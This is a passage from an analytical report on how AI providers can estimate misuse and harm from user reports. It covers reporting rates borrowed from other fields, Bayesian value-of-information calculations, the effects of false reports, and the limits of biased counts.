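1. They estimated how many people in the US use any chatbot each week, using ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of web traffic to AI services and the share of its users who are American. The result rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
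2. OpenAI had stated that around 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying this to all chatbots gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. From OpenAI's tests of successive models, they estimated that 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gave about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

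| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching database entries | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Harm rate | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |
| Entries per million harmful conversations | 0.8 | 3 | 3.6 |

On these estimates, the harm rate fell by almost half, while the number of database entries per harmful conversation, a rough measure of the reporting rate, grew. An analyst who knew only the entries and the exposure would divide the sixfold rise in entries by the threefold rise in exposure and conclude that the harm rate had doubled.

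Entries can be compared only roughly with conversations because they are different units. Of the 12 entries for 2025, six described individual people, three described safety tests and three were broader stories, including one about OpenAI's own figures. The language model estimated that the 2025 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm in total, compared with two for 2024. Almost all of that increase came from two of the broader stories.

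The estimates depend on strong assumptions. Mengesha and colleagues assume that people using other chatbots have these conversations as often as ChatGPT users do, and that the other chatbots respond equally well. ChatGPT's share of use fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years, so any error in these assumptions affects the 2025 estimates more. The assumptions may be weakest for services such as Character.AI, whose characters tend to agree with users and are popular with teenagers. Most of the high-profile suicide cases involve teenagers.

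They also apply the 0.15% to both years, although OpenAI published it in October 2025. They may count conversations longer than a week more than once. OpenAI tested its models on what it called challenging conversations, so the 60% probably overstates how often ordinary ones went wrong. That would affect the number of harmful conversations more than the trend.

To allow for such errors, they assume that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. Under these assumptions, the chance that the harm rate fell is a little over 80%. They then apply a further discount because the direction isn't certain, which leaves 59% for "mitigating", 32% for "unclassifiable" and 10% for "escalating".

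The conclusion that database entries grew faster than the harm has better support. Entries grew sixfold, while the 95% range for growth in harmful conversations, using the same margins, reaches only about 4.4-fold. But there were only two entries in 2024, so some of the growth in entries could be chance.

### Why cyberattacks and deepfake scams were unclassifiable

Mengesha and colleagues got a clearer result for self-driving cars, because US regulators require companies to report certain crashes and the industry publishes the miles driven. Reported crashes rose from 537 to 1,021 between 2024 and 2025, but the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. The method assigned 91% to "mitigating". It failed on two kinds of misuse for which nobody collects equivalent data.

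Mengesha and colleagues looked at AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial companies. In data from the telecoms company Verizon, breaches at financial companies with at least 1,000 employees fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. They attribute the fall mostly to noise and to changes in which organisations gave Verizon data. Almost every recorded incident at a large company was a breach, probably because these companies must disclose breaches but can deal with failed attacks privately. No source counted AI-enabled attacks separately. The number of attempted attacks would be the right measure of exposure, but attackers don't announce their attempts and targets don't always notice them.

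For investment scams that use deepfakes, Mengesha and colleagues used complaints made to the FBI. Investment fraud complaints rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. Only about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, but about 62,000 concerned a type of cryptocurrency scam that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. Estimates of how many complaints involved AI could therefore differ by a factor of 14, depending on whether they rely on what victims noticed or on how such scams usually work. Exposure was even harder to estimate. Security companies report sharp rises in deepfakes, such as a 1,300% rise in attempted fraud against call centres, but these figures don't show how many Americans received a fraudulent investment offer. Harm and exposure both seemed to be growing, but the researchers couldn't tell which was growing faster.

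Unlike an outside analyst, an AI provider knows how many conversations or edits took place, but it may not know which of them helped someone commit a crime.

### Measured reporting rates

To measure a reporting rate, researchers need a second, more complete count of the harm. In medicine, they can get one by following patients closely or searching their records, then check how many of the side effects they found had reached the official reporting system. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 6% of side effects had been reported, and in the middle half of the studies the rate ranged from 2% to 18%.

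Studies of adverse drug reactions found that most serious cases went unreported. In general practice, a median of 80% of serious or severe reactions went unreported, compared with 95% of all reactions. In hospital studies, the figure for serious reactions was 95%.

Mild harms can be reported at far lower rates. Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022), who work for a maker of eye medicines, compared two sources of data in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*. For one glaucoma drug, the company had received reports of 75 reactions from about 195 million daily doses sold across Latin America. When staff telephoned 246 patients in Peru over 60 days, they found 94 reactions in fewer than 15,000 daily doses. By that comparison, about one reaction in 17,000 (0.006%) was reported. The telephone sample was small, and patients may not have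 used every dose sold, but neither problem could explain more than a small part of the gap.

The reports also gave a distorted picture of the reactions people had. Eye irritation made up 81% of the reactions that staff found by telephone but only 25% of those that people reported themselves. By the same calculation, other reactions were about 12 times as likely as eye irritation to lead to a report. Every reaction found by telephone was mild, whereas about a quarter of the reported ones were moderate or severe. But the reports covered 36 kinds of reaction, and the telephone calls only 11. User reports of AI misuse may likewise help reveal unusual harms but be a poor guide to which harms are common.

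Fraud is closer to misuse because someone causes the harm deliberately. Anderson (2021), in *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?*, used three surveys that the US Federal Trade Commission sponsored between 2005 and 2017. About 45% of victims had complained to someone beyond family and friends, most often the seller or manufacturer. Only 4.8% had complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, a private body that handles consumer complaints. That share ranged from about 20% for debt-relief fraud to less than 1% for fraudulent weight-loss products.

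These differences can greatly change an estimate of total victims when analysts borrow a reporting rate from elsewhere. Mengesha and colleagues use the 4.8% rate to suggest that the 62,000 cryptocurrency complaints in 2025 might represent about 1.24 million victims. The debt-relief rate would give about 310,000, and the weight-loss rate would give more than 6 million.

The best-known figure for an online platform comes from Arturo Bejar, a former head of user safety at Facebook who returned to work on Instagram as a consultant. In an October 2021 email to Mark Zuckerberg, Bejar wrote that 51% of Instagram users had had a bad or harmful experience in the past week, 1% of those people had reported it, and Instagram had taken down the content in 2% of the reported cases. Senator Blumenthal's office included the email in *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents* (2023).

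The 51% seems to come from an internal survey that Instagram ran in the summer of 2021, which became public as a court exhibit in 2024. The company asked a random sample of users about bad experiences, almost 240,000 people according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*. The 22 issues included bullying and unwanted sexual advances, but also too many ads, app crashes and posts that too few people saw. Few people would report an app crash as harmful content, so the reporting rate for bullying was probably higher than 1%. Each person also answered questions about only five issues, chosen at random, so the share who had experienced at least one of the 22 must have been higher than the survey's 51.6%.

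Self-reported surveys do have problems, and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, has called them "notoriously problematic", according to Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude* (2026). Bejar's email gave 24.4% as the share of users aged 13 to 15 who had received unwanted advances in the past week, but that figure covered only users who had already said they'd had a bad experience. The corrected share was 13%, as Bejar (2023) explained in *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* to the US Senate. People also misremember dates, so Instagram offered the answer "Yes, but more than 7 days ago" to keep them from counting older events as part of the past week. Even if the survey had counted twice as many bad experiences as happened, correcting for that would raise a reporting rate of 1% to only 2%.

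Surveys of British children give higher rates, partly because they ask different questions. Internet Matters' *Understanding and improving how children report online harm* (2025) found that 71% of children had experienced something they could have reported and that 36% had reported it. A child who reported one incident out of twenty would presumably be included in the 36%. The Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank, cites data from the UK regulator Ofcom showing that 12% of children aged 11 to 17 used a reporting tool in response to harmful content.

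The amount of harm people report in such surveys also depends on the wording. In Ofcom's *Children's online experiences research report* (2026), 24% of children aged 11 to 17 recalled seeing something inappropriate in the past four weeks that had upset, scared or bothered them. When Ofcom showed them a list of harmful content, 73% said they had seen at least one item on it. For the same number of user reports, the reporting rate calculated from the second figure would be about a third of the rate calculated from the first.

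If the photo-editing provider's 30 reports were all genuine, these rates would imply very different amounts of harm:

| Where the rate comes from | Reporting rate | Harmful edits behind 30 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content seen by UK children | 12% | 250 |
| Drug reactions, median study | 6% | 500 |
| Fraud complaints to agencies and Better Business Bureaus | 4.8% | 625 |
| Bad experiences on Instagram | 1% | 3,000 |
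| Reactions to a glaucoma drug | 0.006% | 500,000 |

A measured reporting rate for AI chatbots is hard to find. Mengesha and colleagues don't give one, and they found no public source with a complete count even of the harmful conversations in their case study. The provider therefore has to use a rate from another setting or measure its own, for example by checking how many of the harmful edits in a random audit had led to a report. Ofcom's 12% is probably too high for misuse, because the children in its survey had seen the content themselves and knew which app it was on, whereas the subject of a fake photograph may not know that it exists or where it came from.

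### Why people don't report

Many people don't report harm because they don't know that they can. *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 13 studies. The most common reason for not reporting was ignorance, such as not recognising a reaction or not knowing how to report it. This reason appeared in 10 of the studies and applied to between 11% and 73% of patients. Some patients saw no need to report because they believed that only safe drugs reach the market. Others found reporting too much work or had heard nothing back after an earlier report.

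None of the 13 studies on motives described the people who didn't respond, and in the largest only 6% of those invited took part. People who ignore a questionnaire about reporting are probably also less likely to report a side effect, so these studies may miss the most typical non-reporters.

Frequent exposure to harmful content can also discourage people from reporting it. Participants in the UK government's *The right moment for digital safety* came across so much problematic content that they preferred to scroll past it rather than act each time. People who do report may see little result. In the Ofcom data that the Lisbon Council presents, children said platforms removed the content after 41% of reports before new safety duties took effect and after 27% afterwards, although platforms became more likely to tell them they would look into it.

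Willingness to report also differs between groups. Anderson found that more educated people were more likely to complain, as did Costa and colleagues. Consumer Action's *New report* (2018) cites a Federal Trade Commission study of fraud in which residents of heavily Black areas were 44% less likely to complain, relative to their rate of victimisation, and residents of heavily Hispanic areas were 36% less likely. A provider that ranks harms by number of reports may give too little weight to harms that mostly affect people who rarely complain.

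The design of a provider's reporting form also affects which harms get reported. Bejar describes how Facebook, before 2015, worked with teenagers to rewrite the questions it asked when they reported bullying or harassment. The share of users aged 13 and 14 who completed the process rose from 11% to 82%, even though the new version had more steps and covered more problems. A provider that makes a similar improvement should expect more reports the following month even if misuse has not increased.

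### When reports rise without more harm

Publicity can have the same effect, as with the newspaper story in the first section that linked to the report form. If such a story also named the photo-editing tool in the fake nude image example, the share of people who connect the image to the right system might rise from 50% to 100%, and the share who know where to report it from 20% to 60%. Reports would then rise sixfold with no change in the number of images. Some readers might also learn from the story how to make such images, so the provider can't safely attribute the whole rise to publicity.

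Even afterwards, it's difficult to tell a rise in harm from a rise in reporting. Entries in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to Booth, and those about malicious use have risen eightfold since 2022. Atherton says that greater media scrutiny of AI explains part of the overall rise, but doesn't estimate how much.

A change in reporting rules can also look like a change in harm. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents* (Leitzen, Dubrall and colleagues, 2021) found that German reports almost doubled between 2017 and 2018, mainly because non-serious ones rose 3.7-fold. The number of children had fallen since 2000, and prescriptions per child had risen only slightly since 2004. Leitzen and colleagues suggest that new reporting obligations were among the causes. Drug companies also began sending far more of the reports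 straight to the European database instead of through the German authorities. A provider that compared only the totals might have concluded that harm had almost doubled.

Duplicates are easier to detect but can be just as misleading. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects news about AI incidents. Articles about one event that appear more than four days apart may become separate entries. Mengesha and colleagues found 8 matching entries about self-harm for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Providers have the same problem if fifty people report one widely shared image, and the opposite problem if one report covers hundreds of images from the same account. A provider has to decide whether it is counting images, victims or offenders before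 it can define a duplicate.

People may also send false reports on purpose. Members of an online forum could agree to report a custom chatbot they dislike, or a competitor could try to make a product look dangerous. Evidence of how often this happens to AI providers is hard to find. If a provider assumes that 5% of harmful edits lead to a report, it will count each report as 20 harmful edits, so 60 coordinated false reports would add 1,200 harmful edits that never happened to its estimate. The lower the assumed reporting rate, the more each false report inflates the estimate, which also affects how useful further reports are. Staff can reject many false reports by checking the image or conversation, but not those that describe something the provider can't trace.

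Rejecting reports is also difficult because a sincere report may describe nothing that breaks the rules. Bejar testified that well over 90% of the issues people reported to Facebook before 2015 didn't technically violate its policy. In half of the cases that teenagers rated as their most intense bad experiences, the content looked harmless to staff. Bejar's daughter, for example, posted a video about cars and received the comment "Get back to the kitchen", which upset her but was far from breaking Instagram's rules. Such reports are false positives if the provider is measuring how often people break its rules, but they may be the most useful reports it has for learning whether those rules are too narrow.

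## What does reporting bias do to the value of more reports?

The standard EVSI calculation assumes unbiased observations, but a count of user reports is biased. If one harmful use in 20 leads to a report, the count will on average be a twentieth of the true number, no matter how long the provider collects reports. A provider that knows the rate can multiply the count by 20, so this bias alone matters little. Reports lose much of their value when the provider doesn't know the rate, and they can make its decisions worse when it is confident in the wrong rate.

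### Reports as readings from an imperfect instrument

Engineers who inspect pipelines and bridges have a standard way to describe imperfect data. Someone who measures the depth of corrosion in a pipe gets

reading = true depth + bias + noise

The bias is a constant error, as when an instrument always reads half a millimetre too deep. The noise varies from one reading to the next. The inspector may also miss the corrosion altogether, so the model includes a probability of detection, which is higher for larger damage. Bias, noise and missed detection each have a rough counterpart in user reports.

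| Inspecting a pipe | Counting user reports |
|---|---|
| True depth of the corrosion | True number of harmful uses |
| Probability of detection | Reporting rate |
| Constant error in the instrument | False reports that arrive every month |
| Noise | Chance variation in who happens to report |
| A stretch of pipe that nobody inspected | People who have no way to report |

The case in the last row is different from a missed defect. If an inspector examines a pipe and finds nothing, that is some evidence that the pipe is sound, and a better instrument makes the evidence stronger. If nobody examines the pipe, there is no evidence either way. Similarly, a month without reports is mildly reassuring about harm to people who have a report button, but it is no evidence about harm to people who don't.

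Di Francesco, Langtry and colleagues (2023), in *System Effects in Identifying Risk-Optimal Data Requirements for Digital Twins of Structures*, valued several kinds of data for maintaining a railway bridge in Staffordshire, England. They accounted for imperfections in the data through the likelihood in Bayes' rule. They found that less precise strain readings were less valuable or, at best, equally valuable, and they add that the same holds for biased or missing data.

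### If the provider knows the reporting rate

In the chatbot example, misuse is either rare (100 harmful uses a month) or common (1,000), and the provider gives "common" a probability of 30%. It would therefore keep its safeguard, and learning which is true before deciding would be worth $180,000. Suppose the provider can read user reports about last month's conversations before it decides about the coming month. Reading them doesn't delay the decision, because they have already arrived.

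Suppose also that 5% of harmful uses lead to a report and that no reports are false. The provider should then expect 5 reports if the misuse is rare and 50 if it is common. To find the number at which it should tighten the safeguard, it can work with odds, which are the probability of "common" divided by the probability of "rare". With Poisson counts, Bayes' rule gives

odds after n reports = (0.3 / 0.7) × 10ⁿ × e^(−45)

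Each additional report multiplies the odds by 10, because 50 is ten times 5. The factor e^(−45) makes the odds very low when there are few reports, because the provider would expect many more if the misuse were common. The action threshold is a probability of 1/3, or odds of 1/2, which the formula reaches at n = 19.6. The provider should therefore tighten the safeguard if it has 20 or more reports. The probability that the misuse is common would be 11% with 19 reports and 55% with 20.

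Counts close to 20 almost never occur if the average is 5 or 50, so this rule leads to the wrong choice less than one time in a million. The reports are worth about $180,000, nearly as much as knowing the truth, even though 95% of the harmful uses go unreported.

| What the provider knows | Average reports if rare | Average reports if common | Tighten at | EVSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% reported, none false | 5 | 50 | 20 | $180,000 |
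| 0.5% reported, none false | 0.5 | 5 | 3 | $155,000 |
| 5% reported, plus 30 false reports on average | 35 | 80 | 55 | $179,500 |

These values are so high because the reports are as informative as a large random audit. An audit of 5,000 conversations would cost $50,000 and find, on average, 0.5 harmful uses if the misuse were rare and 5 if it were common. When the reporting rate is known to be 0.5%, the average number of reports is the same in each case, so the reports are exactly as informative as that audit. At a rate of 5%, they are as informative as an audit of 50,000 conversations.

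The statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that if someone could produce one source of data from another by adding randomness unrelated to the truth, the original source is worth at least as much for any decision. A provider with a 5% reporting rate could discard nine out of ten reports at random to get what a 0.5% rate would have given it, and it could mix in 30 made-up reports. Neither would help it, so no provider should prefer the lower rate or the added false reports, as long as it knows about them. The loss is small in this example because the two possible harm rates are far apart. If "common" meant 200 harmful uses instead of 1,000, a handful of reports would hardly distinguish 200 from 100.

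### If the provider doesn't know the reporting rate

Now suppose the reporting rate is either 5% or 0.5%. The provider considers them equally likely and thinks the rate has nothing to do with how common the misuse is. Here are the four possibilities, with the average number of reports a month and the probability of each.

| | 5% reported | 0.5% reported |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | 5 reports (35%) | 0.5 reports (35%) |
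| Common | 50 reports (15%) | 5 reports (15%) |

Rare misuse that people often report and common misuse that they seldom report both produce 5 reports a month. A provider that sees about 5 should put the probability that misuse is common at 0.15 / (0.35 + 0.15) = 30%, the same as before it saw the reports. Another month or year of reports won't help it tell which explanation is true, because both predict the same number.

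Reports therefore change the decision only if about 50 arrive, which shows that the misuse is common. The probability of this is 15%, and changing the decision then saves $600,000, so the reports are worth $90,000. Even unlimited reports couldn't be worth more, and one month of reports provides nearly all of that value because 50 reports are easy to tell from 5.

The average reporting rate here is 2.75%, so the provider should expect more than five times as many reports as it would at a known rate of 0.5%. Yet the reports are worth $90,000, compared with $155,000 at the known rate.

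The data can't separate two explanations if the harm rate multiplied by the reporting rate is the same in both. Statisticians call this non-identification. The relative probability of the two explanations stays the same as in the prior, however many reports arrive.

The same limit applies when the harm rate and the reporting rate could each take any value. Suppose the provider is unsure of each by a factor of ten in either direction, meaning that the base-10 logarithms of the two rates are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. Even with unlimited reports, the provider would learn only the sum of the logarithms. The standard deviation for the logarithm of the harm rate would fall from 1 to 1/√2, or about 0.71, leaving the provider unsure of the harm rate by a factor of about five. If it had already known the reporting rate to within a factor of two, it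 could learn the harm rate to within a factor of two as well.

In the chatbot example, learning the reporting rate as well as reading the reports would be worth up to $90,000 more than reading the reports alone. All of that extra value comes from months with about 5 reports. After such a month, another month of reports is worth almost nothing, but learning the reporting rate would settle the decision and be worth $180,000. The provider has a 50% chance of seeing about 5 reports, which makes the expected value $90,000.

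Without the reports, knowing the reporting rate would be worth nothing, because the rate doesn't show how common the misuse is. The reports and the rate are worth more together than the sum of their separate values, whereas two audits were worth less. Di Francesco and colleagues mostly found the same pattern as with the audits in the bridge they studied. Perfect inspection was worth 3.32% of the cost of a failure and perfect sensor data 1.67%, but both together were worth only 3.34%. They warn that valuing sources one at a time can also lead to the opposite mistake of overlooking data that is useful only in combination with other data, as the reporting rate is here.

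The $90,000 also depends on the reporting rate being unrelated to the harm rate. If people report this misuse at 5% when it is rare and at 0.5% when it is common, both cases produce 5 reports, so the reports are worth nothing. This could happen if offenders favour a kind of misuse because its victims don't notice. If the rates are reversed, rare misuse produces 0.5 reports and common misuse produces 50, and the reports are worth the full $180,000. This could happen if a problem has to become widespread before people learn they can report it.

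### If the provider relies on the wrong rate

A provider that has never thought about reporting rates may just guess one. Suppose it assumes 5% and so decides to tighten the safeguard at 20 reports, but the true rate is 0.5%. Even if the misuse is common, it will get about 5 reports and almost never reach 20. The reports are worth nothing to it, because it leaves the safeguard unchanged, as it would have done without them.

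The mistake distorts the provider's beliefs more than its decision. Suppose the misuse is common and 5 reports arrive. A provider that knew the reporting rate was 0.5% would raise its probability that the misuse is common from 30% to 99.8%, but the mistaken provider lowers it to almost zero. If the mistaken provider then calculates whether an audit would be worthwhile, it will find that even perfect information is worth less than a cent.

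False reports cause the opposite mistake. Suppose the reporting rate really is 5%, but 30 false reports also arrive in an average month, perhaps from an organised campaign, and the provider doesn't allow for them. It will get about 35 reports if the misuse is rare and 80 if it is common. Both are above 20, so it nearly always tightens the safeguard. Always tightening costs $400,000, $30,000 more than the provider could have expected to pay without looking at any reports. The same reports are worth $179,500 to a provider that knows about the 30 false ones, as the table above shows.

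A provider that assumes a rate of 0.5% when the true rate is 5% also overreacts. It tightens safeguards at 3 reports, a number it will usually get even if the misuse is rare, and ends up about $4,000 worse off than if it hadn't looked at any reports.

With 30 false reports, the provider could often notice that something is wrong. If it believes the average must be 5 or 50, a count of 35 should make it suspicious, because 35 is far too high for an average of 5, and an average of 50 would produce a count that low less than 2% of the time. It is harder for the provider to notice that it has assumed too high a reporting rate. When the misuse is common but people seldom report it, the provider gets about 5 reports, exactly what it expects when the misuse is rare. The count therefore looks normal even though keeping the safeguard does the most damage in this case.

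Parsons and Bao (2018), in *The Value of Information in Retrospect*, suggest a check that could help a provider that has already made many such decisions. They estimate how much a piece of data improved a decision, then divide by the improvement expected beforehand. If the model is right, this ratio averages one. In US employment figures for 1947 to 1962, they found that the 1951 figure influenced the results more than two and a half times as much as expected, which is a reason to check either that figure or the model.

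The chatbot provider that assumes a 5% rate expects its reports to be worth $180,000. If they lead it to tighten the safeguard, it will estimate afterwards that they saved $600,000, a ratio of 3.3. If it keeps the safeguard unchanged, the ratio is zero. Suppose it makes ten similar decisions about unrelated kinds of misuse. If its model were right, the chance of tightening all ten times would be about six in a million, so the provider would soon notice a steady flow of false reports. The chance of never tightening would be about 3%, which is weaker evidence of a problem, and the provider might conclude that it had just been too pessimistic about misuse.

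### Why free information can make a decision worse

The theorem on free evidence in the second section appears to imply that reading free reports could not cost the provider $30,000. According to *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 2022), L. J. Savage and I. J. Good each proved a version of the theorem. Good published his proof in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

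The argument is short. Whatever the reports turn out to contain, the provider can still do what it would have done without them. The best option in the light of the reports therefore has an expected cost no higher than that of the original choice. This is true for every possible set of reports, so it is also true on average:

E[min E[C(d, θ) | X]] ≤ min E[C(d, θ)]

EVSI is the right-hand side minus the left, so it can't be negative.

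The proof assumes that the information is free and that collecting it doesn't change the facts that matter. A public appeal for reports might violate the second assumption by teaching some readers how to misuse the system. The proof also assumes that the decision maker updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and can ignore what it learns. Graves extends Good's argument to people who update on uncertain information, so the guarantee still holds for a provider whose staff are only fairly confident that a report is genuine.

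The provider with 30 false reports meets all of these conditions and still loses money, because every average in the inequality uses the provider's own probabilities. Under those probabilities the reports are worth $180,000, and the theorem guarantees only that this figure won't be negative. Averaging with the probabilities that actually produce the reports gives a loss of $30,000. Good's proof doesn't cover a provider that chooses the cheapest option under one model when the reports come from another. The provider was free to ignore the reports, but under its model it had no reason to.

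Blackwell's result has the same limit. It shows that adding noise to data can't make it worth more to someone who knows how the noise arises. A provider that mistakes the noise for signal can do worse with noisy data than with no data.

### Putting the bias into the calculation

The most direct remedy is to treat the bias as one more unknown. Health economists have reason to do this because they often have to choose between a randomised trial and a cheaper but more biased study of existing records. In *It's Time to Choose the Study Design!*, Shavit, Leshno and colleagues (2007) propose quantifying each study design's bias so that analysts can compare designs by their cost and the quality of the resulting decisions.

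Two recent papers use simulation to do this for EVSI. In *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information accounting for missing data*, Benetti, Baio and Heath (2026) simulated complete trials, deleted about half of the outcomes, and filled the gaps with predictions from a standard statistical method. They tried this with a simple textbook model of 100 patients and a more realistic chemotherapy model of 1,000.

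| Which outcomes were missing | Fall in EVSI, simple model | Fall in EVSI, chemotherapy model |
|---|---|---|
| Depended on the patient's age and other illnesses | 13% | 10% |
| Depended on the outcome as well | 29% | 19% |

The second row is closer to user reporting, where what happened to people affects whether the provider hears from them. But the simulations fixed in advance how strongly the outcome affected the chance of data being missing, so the losses are comparable to the drop from $180,000 to $155,000 at a known reporting rate of 0.5%. They don't cover cases where the analyst is unsure of this pattern, which is the provider's more serious problem.

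Benetti, Baio and Heath (2026), in *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information for Observational Studies*, examined studies in which the treated and untreated patients differ from the start. They simulated a randomised trial, then removed patients so that the treated group became younger than the untreated group. They then gave more weight to the kinds of patients who had become scarce, which corrects the bias but makes the result less precise. In the simple model, about 180 patients from such a study were as informative as 100 from a randomised trial. In the chemotherapy model, it took about 2,250 patients to match 1,000, while a common rule of thumb would have suggested 1,792. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) fell as the difference between the groups grew.

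In those studies, more data can make up for the bias because the analyst has recorded each patient's age and can correct for it. The chatbot provider has no record of the people who didn't report, so collecting more reports can't make up for the bias.

The provider can still use the simulation from the second section if it changes the first three steps. In step 1, it draws a reporting rate and an average number of false reports as well as a harm rate. In step 2, it uses all three to simulate a month of reports. In step 3, it applies Bayes' rule to every combination of the three that could have produced that number of reports, without assuming that it knows the reporting rate it drew. With the two equally likely reporting rates and no false reports, the simulation will give an answer of about $90,000 and a best rule of tightening at 19 reports.

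### Calculating a range of values

To include reporting bias in the calculation, the provider must assign a probability to each possible reporting rate, and it may have no good basis for choosing those probabilities. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, suggests calculating the value of information under every set of probabilities that the evidence allows, then reporting the lowest and highest results. The research is worthwhile under every set if both results exceed its cost, and under none if both are lower. If the cost falls between them, the answer depends on an assumption that the evidence doesn't settle.

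Iskandar's example is a choice between standard care and a treatment that reduces the side effects of chemotherapy. The model has 12 versions, one for each combination of sources for the treatment's effect, the patients' initial risk and their risk of dying in hospital. Under the version an analyst might have used alone, perfect information was worth about £329 per patient. Across all 12 versions and every mixture of them, its value ranged from £84 to £514. If the research had to be worth at least £250 per patient, the £329 figure would have supported it, but some of the other versions or mixtures would not. Which option was better for patients also depended on the version.

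We can do the same for one month of reports about the chatbot. In the table, we vary the probability that the reporting rate is 5% rather than 0.5%, and keep everything else the same.

| Probability that the rate is 5% | Value of the reports | Probability of "common" after exactly 5 reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $155,000 | 99.8% |
| 25% | $115,000 | 56% |
| 50% | $90,000 | 30% |
| 75% | $135,000 | 12.5% |
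| 100% | $180,000 | Almost 0% |

The value is lowest, about $83,000, when the probability is about 46%. A provider that tested only the two extremes would have found a range of $155,000 to $180,000 and missed this lower value. Iskandar proves that EVSI can be lowest between the extremes. If the same option is best beforehand under every assumption, as keeping the safeguard is here, EVSI is always highest at one of the extremes, but its lowest value may be somewhere between them.

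Whatever the provider believes about the reporting rate, it should read and check the reports if doing so costs $20,000 and should not if it costs $200,000. At $100,000, the decision depends on that belief.

The range shows whether the reports are worth reading, but the provider also needs a rule for acting on them. One option Iskandar discusses is to choose the rule with the best result under the least favourable assumption. Among rules of the form "tighten at n reports or more", this gives n = 6.

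| Rule | Gain if 5% is reported | Gain if 0.5% is reported |
|---|---|---|
| Tighten at 3 or more | −$4,000 | $155,000 |
| Tighten at 6 or more | $99,000 | $69,000 |
| Tighten at 20 or more | $180,000 | $0 |

If the two rates are equally likely, tightening at 6 reports gains about $84,000 on average, which is only $6,000 less than the best rule for that case, but the average gain is at least $69,000 whichever rate is true. This seems worthwhile for a provider that doesn't trust its own guess about reporting. But with a wide range of assumptions, such a rule can become very cautious, because a single extreme possibility may determine it.

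Giving up a single set of probabilities also creates a theoretical problem. Bradley and Steele's *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016) shows that Good's theorem doesn't hold for people with imprecise beliefs, at least under the plausible decision theories for such beliefs. Such a person may even have reason to avoid free evidence. Iskandar finds that this problem doesn't arise for someone who judges each plan by its worst case, makes the whole plan in advance and can choose a plan that ignores the evidence. A provider that sets its rule before counting the reports is in that position.

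### Is the prior on bias only guesswork?

A sceptic could say that all of this replaces one unknown with another. The provider didn't know the harm rate, so it guessed at the reporting rate, and the answer now depends on that guess. The literature offers some support for this objection. Benetti (2026), in *Methodologies for complex health economic modeling*, reports that the method for observational studies appears highly sensitive to the patient characteristics the analyst chooses to simulate, and calls for more work on this before anyone relies on the method in practice.

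But a provider that ignores reporting bias is also making a guess. Treating 30 reports as 30 harmful uses assumes a reporting rate of 100%, which is almost certainly wrong given the measured rates in the previous section. It is also a much stronger assumption than an even chance that the rate is 5% or 0.5%. Stating the assumed rate explicitly at least lets other people challenge it.

How much the provider's guess about reporting rates matters depends on the decision. The table of probabilities shows that reading the reports for $20,000 is worthwhile whatever the provider assumes about the two rates. If about 50 reports arrive, every assumption in the table that gives the 5% rate any real chance leads to the same choice about whether to act on them, and so does a rate of 0.5%, since 50 is far above 3. If only 5 arrive, the probability of "common" could be anywhere from almost zero to almost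 one, and it crosses the action threshold of 1/3 when the provider gives the 5% rate a probability of about 46%. The sceptic is right in that case, because the provider's choice depends almost entirely on its guess rather than on the reports.

The range also depends on judgement because, as Iskandar acknowledges, the analyst has to choose a set of assumptions that includes every defensible one and leaves out the implausible ones. The range of $83,000 to $180,000 still rests on the assumption that the reporting rate is unrelated to the harm rate. If the provider also allows for the possibility that people always report 5% of cases when misuse is rare and 0.5% when it is common, the bottom of the range falls to zero, and the provider can no longer conclude from the calculation that the reports are worth even $20,000. Whether to allow for this possibility depends on what the provider knows about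 the misuse, especially whether its victims are likely to find out.

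## Can the bias be measured or avoided?

A provider that receives 5 reports and doesn't know the reporting rate can measure the harm without using reports, estimate the reporting rate, or ask a question it can still answer with a biased count. The table lists the main methods and the assumption each depends on.

| Method | What goes in | What it estimates | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit | Conversations or views drawn at random | Harm rate | Reviewers recognise harm when they see it |
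| Survey | Answers from a random sample of people | Share of people harmed, share who reported it | People notice the harm and answer accurately |
| Automated analysis | Large batches of conversations | Common patterns of use | Misuse forms a recognisable, repeated pattern |
| Duplicate reports | Repeat reports of the same event | Reporting rate | Several people can see the event and report it independently |
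| Capture–recapture | Two lists of harmful uses | Total number, including those on neither list | Being on one list doesn't affect the chance of being on the other |
| Comparison between groups | Reports sorted by group | Groups harmed more than average | Reporting rates don't differ much between groups |

Misuse puts all of these assumptions under strain, because offenders hide what they do and victims may never find out.

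### Random audits and rare harms

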